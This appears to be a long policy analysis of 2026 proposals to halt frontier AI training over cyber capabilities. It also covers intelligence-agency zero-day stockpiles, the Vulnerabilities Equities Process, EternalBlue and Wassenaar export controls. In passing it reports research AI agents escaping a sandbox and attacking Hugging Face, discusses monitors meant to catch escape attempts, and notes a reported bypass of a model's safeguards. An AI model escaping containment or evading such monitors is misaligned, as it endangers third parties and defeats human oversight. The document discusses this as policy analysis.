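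No cyber capability threshold triggered Anthropic's training delay. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. But that threshold concerns research speed, and Amodei presents the delay as voluntary. The case shows that a leading company will sometimes postpone training by choice, but it provides little evidence about whether a threshold could make a company do so against its will.

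It is hard to estimate how much progress Anthropic loses by the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace applied to the delayed model, a six-week delay would hold back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

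Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. They come mainly from the teams that make models more capable, so this could slow the company more than the delay does. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other factors may have affected the price.

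### A government power to block training

Amodei wants Congress to base a law on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
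4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors.
5. The government can stop a company from training or deploying a model that passes "certain capability thresholds" unless its safety and security have kept pace.

If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the second principle would also let the government block a model's release, internal use or further training, "subject to a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

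Suppose a tester finds that a model still in training can take over a copy of a ferry company's network. Under the fifth principle, the tester would then have to examine the developer's protections, including whether a thief could copy the weights and whether monitors would detect the model trying to leave its sandbox. Training could continue if the protections matched the model's ability. Otherwise, the government could stop it until the developer had improved them. This is an if-then commitment like OpenAI's, except that the government makes the decision instead of the company that bears the cost of halting.

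Amodei suggests that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to make the decision. It would work from the company's risk assessment, the test results and the evaluators' observations. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would also run simulated cyberattacks on the company to see how well it protects its weights.

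The mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and other threats to national security. But the phrase "certain capability thresholds" does not specify which cyber abilities would count. A model that coaches novices, one that finds zero-days and one that carries out attacks on its own could each qualify, depending on how Congress or the agency defined the threshold. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline.

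Anthropic's earlier regulatory framework, released in June alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more specific about which companies the law would cover. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, but it only determines who has to follow the framework's rules. Anthropic wants to review the limits at least once a year and eventually replace them with capability thresholds, because the computation needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

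The June plan compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass an inspection before they enter service. In November, Amodei explicitly asked for a power over training inside the company, which would cover an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He is open to it but prefers the thresholds, because they give a company a reason to invest in safety by letting it resume work once it makes its models safer. A computing limit is easier to verify but doesn't provide that incentive.

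### Why Amodei still opposes a pause

In the essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His opposition to a pause is compatible with his proposed law as long as safeguards usually catch up with models. The pause he rejects would stop everyone indefinitely, whereas his law would stop a particular model until its safeguards caught up. If models became able to break out of any sandbox engineers could build, a regulator applying his rule would have to block every developer that reached the threshold, possibly for years, which would be very close to the pause he opposes.

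So a lot depends on Amodei's belief that safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out if the belief were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states, but not Amodei's other two reasons.

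### What other laws and agreements could stop

Several other rules and bills already address dangerous AI models. They differ greatly in what the government can do and when.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act shortly after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, developers would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut a system down entirely. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year,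 so 25 days of maximum fines could equal a year's revenue from the smallest covered system.

But the bill defines an incident as something that happens outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. HotHardware concludes that the attack on Hugging Face would fall outside the law. A government lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. Even then, the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, and most of the attack came from a research model that no customer could use. HotHardware thinks the exclusion makes sense, because nobody wants to punish companies for testing their models. But an order to contain an attack need not be a punishment, and the fact that OpenAI was running a test did not make Hugging Face any less exposed.

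California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Those risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or causes over $1 billion in damage. Unlike the Beijing red line, SB 53 specifies how to count losses, which must come from a single incident. A model that took $3 million from each of 400 companies in separate attacks might not meet the definition.

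California can't order a halt under SB 53, but it can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own published framework. A promise to stop training could therefore become partly enforceable once a company puts it in its framework, though companies can avoid this by promising less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and he suspects that developers will keep one document for the law and another for real decisions. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

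The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the four risks that signatories must always assess is cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Signatories may proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. This rule is closer to a cyber trigger than anything in SB 53, because it applies before release and covers training. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and takes its safeguards into account. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model on the European market, but doing so would not in itself stop a training run in California.

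President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory could use those controls to stop a dangerous run, but nobody could force it to. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

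Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The pause would not depend on a model showing any cyber ability.

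| Rule or proposal | Status | Can cyber capability alone stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Outline of a federal law | No, the developer's safeguards must also fall short |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | No, there must be an incident outside testing |
| SB 53 | In force | No, but California can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | No, the developer must judge the risk unacceptable despite its safeguards |
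| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | No cyber test, since the pause would apply regardless |

### Objections and replies

If an agency has power over training, an administration could use that power against a company it disliked, or spare one it favoured. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the officials who would hold the "kill switch", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei does address this in his June essay, where he asks for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions and limits the blocking power to four kinds of risk, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). But such guarantees can slow an urgent decision. The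 Kill Switch bill favours speed, since a company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must obey the order in the meantime.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objects to the delay as well as the power. In August 2026 he called a similar plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Cyber tests needn't take long, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range lasted less than a day. Arguments about what the result meant could take much longer, so a law would need a deadline for settling them and a rule on whether training could continue in the meantime.

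Sacks and Le Pogam also expect the rules to protect the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and would help with the drafting. Hot Air adds that many of the outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its circle. The size limits in Anthropic's June framework weaken the first complaint, because most start-ups would be exempt. The leading company would also usually reach a capability threshold first, and so face the first halt. The complaint about evaluators is harder to dismiss, since they would judge the companies they depend on for access. Government licensing could require evaluators to disclose their financial and personal ties. Mowshowitz worries instead that companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised.

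Sacks thinks China would win if the United States adopted such rules. If the US lead is the six to 12 months that Amodei estimates, a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of it, and a 90-day waiting period uses up 25% to 50%. If the 90-day period stopped all American progress and Chinese developers didn't wait, the lead would disappear after two to four generations of models. That is the worst case, because companies could keep doing other work while they waited.

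Amodei replies that China should be slowed down too. He wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and better protect companies' model weights and research secrets. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. These steps might protect the lead, but the case for halting would then depend on controls that are hard to enforce. They would not slow Google, which released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was holding back its own.

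Other critics find the plan too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model might become, so a regulator who judges models one at a time could approve dangerous ones. Amodei's embedded evaluators would give the regulator more evidence than test scores, but that doesn't solve the problem if the evaluators can't interpret it.

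Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. He says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. A model that had taken over a simulated network would probably not have met that standard. As Bullock understands it, Anthropic's position is that the draft was a mistake, but he doesn't find this plausible. Amodei says that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

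Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and could pass an AI bill, though the White House might resist. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But the day before, OpenAI's leaders had published a similar idea, that developers should have to prove their safeguards work before passing each new capability threshold. On 3 December, Rojas still said Anthropic would start pretraining in January.

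## Intelligence agencies and their zero-day stockpiles

A law like the one Amodei proposes would let a government stop a company from training a model that can break into hardened systems, even though the same government employs people to do this. Most governments carry out offensive cyber operations, and the United States was among the first and most active, according to *After the Flood* (2026) by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was a cybersecurity coordinator in the Obama White House.

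### Why agencies keep flaws secret

Suppose the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, finds a zero-day in the operating system on the ferry company's server. A hostile country's defence ministry uses the same operating system. If the NSA tells the software's maker, the ferry company and the ministry both get the patch. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can read the ministry's files, but a criminal who finds it too can steal the passenger records.

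Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017). Police also want flaws, and *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a market in which companies and researchers hunt for ones that governments can use when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone.

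A patch can suddenly make an exploit useless, so anyone who depends on exploits needs spares. The spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several exploits and switched between them as technology companies issued patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*.

Intelligence agencies can often manage without a zero-day. According to techUK, the NCSC's 2026 review found that even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that victims could have patched. Zero-days matter most against hardened targets, which do install their patches. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes the ability to use zero-days against such targets, so a rule based on it would stop training at about the point where a model becomes most useful to an intelligence agency.

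### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides which flaws to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" here is an agency's interest in the outcome. The Trump administration published the charter in November 2017, which was the first public explanation of how the process works, according to The Washington Times (2017). Under the charter:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
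2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't agree, a review board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

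Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board, which decides whether the US government discloses the software flaws it finds or keeps them secret. Members include the CIA and the Defense Department, including the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security also have seats, and they have more reason to worry about businesses that an undisclosed flaw leaves exposed.

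The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it. It also considers how useful the flaw is for spying or police work and whether the agency has another way in. Finally, it considers the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. The charter doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so two boards could apply it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

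The process also has exceptions. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can restrict what the government discloses. In 2016, the FBI paid for a tool to open a dead terrorist's iPhone in the San Bernardino case. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw the tool exploited for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

Few figures have been published. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were, or whether the NSA used any of the others before disclosing them. In its first public annual count, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which had first entered the review process in earlier years. It didn't report how many it kept, so nobody outside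 the government can calculate the share disclosed.

The VEP covers individual flaws, not the tools that find them. An agency with a model that can write a new exploit overnight has less need to store exploits, and the charter doesn't require it to submit the model to the board. The volume of flaws is also a problem. Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat* reports the security company's claim that its AI system confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, 99.4% of them absent from public databases. A board that normally meets once a month couldn't debate flaws at that rate. Healey and Daniel argue the process has to change.

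### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Windows miscalculated the size of part of an incoming message and wrote past the memory set aside for it. An attacker could use this error to take control of a computer over a network without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, that it produced excellent intelligence, and that some officials had worried about what would happen if the agency lost control of it.

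A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA hacking tools and began publishing them in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread, using EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything.

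WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its public hospitals. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion by a White House estimate. The damage from NotPetya alone therefore reached Karnofsky's lower figure for a tripwire.

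The charter came out six months after WannaCry. Inside Privacy (2017) attributes the charter's release partly to criticism over allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld. Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, makes the same link.

Far fewer computers would have been exposed to WannaCry in 2017 if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier. Defenders of the NSA can point out that victims had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before the attack, and that up-to-date computers were safe. Criminals might have worked out the flaw from an earlier patch, but they would have had to write their own exploit instead of downloading one the NSA had refined for years.

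An agency can also lose an exploit by using it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a flaw secret is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined this risk using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from an unnamed private group. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

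If a constant share *r* becomes public each year, the share still secret after *t* years is:

(1 − r)ᵗ

If an agency loses 5.7% of its stockpiled flaws each year, about 75% remain after five years (0.943⁵). If it loses 50% each year, about 3% remain (0.5⁵). To keep a stockpile at 100 flaws, the agency has to replace about 6 a year at the lower rate and 50 a year at the higher one.

| Share found by others each year | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 5 years | New flaws needed each year to keep 100 |
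|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | About 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 20 |
| 50% (invented) | 50% | 3% | 50 |

The 20% row uses the upper end of an estimate by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris in *Taking Stock* (2017). They looked at more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and Android, and found that researchers independently discovered 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year.

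Even for 2017, 75% is probably too optimistic. RAND also found that only a quarter of the flaws lasted more than 9.5 years, whereas a constant loss of 5.7% a year would leave 57% at that point. RAND calculated the loss rate and the lifetimes by different methods, and the lifetimes suggest faster losses. Neither the loss rate nor the lifetimes account for the most worrying flaws, those that another country's agency also found and kept secret.

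### What AI does to a stockpile

AI makes a zero-day stockpile cheaper to build. The Atlantic Council expects cheaper vulnerability discovery to help spyware companies as well as states, and to let some governments make their own tools instead of buying them.

But the same models help everyone else find the flaws an agency has stockpiled. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that the supply of useful exploits could shrink if technology companies use AI to search and patch their code continuously, Ofonagoro reports. Joyce, who later became the NSA's cybersecurity director, calls the process a "great cleansing forest fire of old software", according to Daniel in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Daniel, like Carlini and colleagues, expects developers to catch more flaws before release, which would leave fewer to stockpile.

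Nobody has repeated the RAND study since AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities, so the current rate of rediscovery is unknown. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts public disclosures and known attacks. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Any of these disclosures could reveal a flaw that an agency was keeping secret, though most of the flaws are in products or places of no interest to spies.

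The same study gives no sign that attackers are running out of zero-days. They exploited an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, with 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). These figures include only the zero-days that defenders noticed, and the August count may have been a fluke.

In *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), an opinion piece published by Federal News Network, the security firm Xint says its team reproduced several of Mythos's discoveries and found 12 more zero-days in the same code. This suggests that AI systems find overlapping sets of flaws, but Xint has an interest in saying so, and a flaw is easier to find when a team already knows it exists. The independent discoveries that Garrity counted in Anthropic's records are better evidence of overlap.

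An agency could still end up with a larger stockpile. Suppose that without AI it finds six flaws a year and loses 5.7% of its stock annually, so the stock settles at about 105 flaws. If AI lets it find 60 a year but raises the annual loss to 50%, the stock settles at 120, but each flaw lasts about two years on average instead of nearly 18. An agency that wants to watch a ministry for a decade would have to break in repeatedly, risking detection each time.

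The agency would also depend much more on its model. At 60 new flaws a year, it could rebuild most of a lost stockpile in two years. If it lost the model and went back to finding six a year while everyone else kept their models, its stockpile would shrink to about 12. This gives agencies a strong reason to oppose a halt that binds only their own country.

### China's reporting rule

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) applies only to flaws the government knows about. A Chinese rule in force since September 2021 requires any company that makes network products, including software and hardware, to report a flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers need permission to publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not give those details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

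The Chinese government has penalised at least one company for being slow to report a software flaw. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in software used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

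Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023) found that the ministry's system shares the reports with other bodies, which give the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, access to flaws before a patch exists. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers. Neither finding proves that spies used a particular reported flaw, and the rule could also help the government warn Chinese companies. But an intelligence service that can read the reports would probably use them.

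The rule applies no matter who finds the flaw. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a Chinese-made router and reports it to the maker, the maker must tell the ministry within two days. Better AI for defenders could therefore add to China's supply of zero-days as well as help fix them.

### Security services and frontier models in 2026

The NSA was an early user of Mythos. Axios reported in April 2026 that the agency had access to Mythos Preview and that Britain's intelligence services had access through AISI, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

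In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The model could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran, but it isn't clear whether the engineers took part in any operation.

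At the time, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. The Pentagon had demanded to use Claude for all legal purposes, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it out of contracts, but exempted the NSA's supply. The NSA was using Anthropic's tools while the Pentagon argued in court that they endangered national security, which suggests that the agency valued the model highly.

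The NSA also tried Mythos on its own systems and reportedly found several vulnerabilities, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) also describes the break-in as reported rather than established.

Other agencies have used the models for defence. CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, scanned government code with Mythos, according to unnamed sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, then fixed them. A government coordination centre did that work, not GCHQ, Britain's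 signals intelligence agency.

The reports of offensive use rely on unnamed sources and concern the NSA, with no mention of Cyber Command. They predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether any agency uses that model for attacks. Agencies rarely announce such use, so the lack of a report is weak evidence either way.

### The export restriction on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). In response, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

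The government didn't publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the best account of the reason. A partner company, which CNN learned was Amazon, had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. A broader concern was that military or intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit powerful models (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

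Two weeks later, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it revoked the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

The order restricted access for 18 days and didn't require Anthropic to stop training. Officials who feared what Mythos could do wanted to decide who used it. They wanted the same say over GPT-5.6, and asked OpenAI to limit it to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

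The concern about foreigners also made models harder to test. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, but that AISI had resumed its tests by October. An international cyber trigger would need foreign testers, so security services that treat a model as a secret weapon could make the trigger unworkable even if they didn't oppose it.

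### The national-security objection

If Congress required American companies to halt when a model reached Critical, Chinese companies might continue, and the US government could not easily tell. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese law has required organisations to help state intelligence since 2017, and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse. Remler also judges that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

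If a halt stopped the NSA's models from improving while its opponents' models kept getting better, its stockpile would shrink as those models found the same flaws. The agency would also learn less about attacks that other countries were planning. It would be less able to break into Chinese networks to check for secret training runs, so the halt could weaken one of the few ways of verifying it.

Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, relaying the Financial Times, cites a source close to Anthropic who argues that offensive capabilities are needed to strengthen defence because adversaries could build similar tools. An agency that has never built such an attack may not recognise one. President Trump goes further and treats the American lead as a strategic asset, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to an October editorial in The Guardian.

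This is a strong case against a halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a halt that also binds China, provided each side can check on the other.

A technological lead protects even one country less than it seems to, because Americans run the same software as everyone else. The Guardian cited the PHP emergency to argue that the lead offers no protection from disruption. The NSA had a small disruption of this kind in November, when an internal communications system went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been patching a flaw found with heavy AI assistance, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

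Rich countries also have more to lose. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators told Clayton that AI finds flaws and helps attackers exploit them faster than many organisations can respond. They asked for a national defensive effort, not a halt. Remler's own argument partly supports this reply. He wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a model that can run an autonomous cyber campaign threatens the United States even if an American model is better.

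The risk of theft also weakens the objection. The Shadow Brokers took a finite set of tools, and Microsoft could patch the flaws behind them. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model could keep producing new exploits, including for software that nobody has written yet. The NSA couldn't protect its most valuable tools in 2016, and training a better model creates something more valuable to steal. Defenders of continued training can answer that China may soon build an equivalent model anyway, but that answer is weaker if the American lead is large, because a theft would then give away more.

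A halt could also let agencies keep everything they already have. The NSA would still have its stockpile, its copy of Mythos and its human hackers, and could go on using them to watch for violations, but it would not get the next model. If the halt also bound China and the makers of open-weight models, others' ability to find the flaws the NSA has stockpiled would improve more slowly, so its exploits might last longer than without a halt. Otherwise, the NSA would be stuck with an ageing model while others found those flaws and its stockpile shrank.

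### Could a halt exempt the military?

Governments often exempt their security services from technology rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The effect of an exemption on a halt depends on whether it covers using a model or training one.

Letting intelligence agencies use existing models leaves a training halt mostly intact, because using a model doesn't train a more capable one. A halt on training would not stop agencies from attacking people with existing models, or from getting more out of those models with better tools and more computing power.

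Letting intelligence agencies train new frontier models would largely defeat the purpose of a halt. Few organisations have the money, chips and staff to train such a model, so an agency would probably hire one of the companies that the halt was meant to stop. The company would then do the same training for a different customer. Its AI agents could still escape during tests, and a spy could still steal the weights.

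An exemption would also have to apply to every party. China has spent years trying to remove the barriers between civilian and military technology, as Remler describes, so it could plausibly call almost any training run military. American officials might make the same claim about a run at a company with NSA contracts. Inspectors counting chips under a treaty like MIRI's would have to stay out of any data centre a government declared secret, and a government would put a run it wanted to hide in one of those.

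Adapting a model is harder to classify. NSA engineers might only have connected Mythos to the agency's tools, or they might have trained it further on the agency's own exploits. Since much recent progress comes from post-training, an unlimited right to "adapt" a model could become a right to build a better one. A treaty could allow connecting tools and prohibit any change to the weights. That rule is clear, but only someone with access to the agency's copy could check compliance. Agencies would resist giving a foreign inspector that access, because their adaptations could reveal what they planned to attack.

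Domestic enforcement has a similar problem. Yona (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* that, under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would act with the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce secretary. The intelligence director oversees agencies that want the models. According to CNA, Clayton, the current director, also heads the president's AI task force, and its vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead. Excluding intelligence officials would waste expertise, because they know better than most what a model can do in an attack. But if they also have a vote on whether training stops, they would be deciding whether to give up their own tool, much as the NSA does when the review board considers one of its zero-days.

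## Wassenaar controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments have tried to restrict hacking tools by international agreement while their own agencies kept using them. The main attempt came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that has kept common lists of weapons and sensitive technology since 1996. Members agree on the lists by consensus. Each member then writes them into its own law and decides which exports to license, and no inspector checks its decisions.

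On 4 December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had 41 members, including the United States and Russia, according to cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). China wasn't a member, and neither was Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based.

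The drafters were thinking of products like FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police, according to Just Security. The maker told these customers that FinFisher could install itself unnoticed by exploiting weaknesses in how programs update themselves.

### How the definition caught researchers

The definition, which Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) quote in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”*, covers software "specially designed or modified" to avoid monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections, such as a sandbox. The software must also do at least one of two things:

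- take data from the device or change data on it;
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

An exploit that breaks out of the sealed-off part of the ferry company's server would meet this definition. Members control the systems and programs specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it, but they don't control the intrusion software itself. According to Just Security, the drafters wanted to separate exploits from surveillance products, which take far more labour and supporting software to build.

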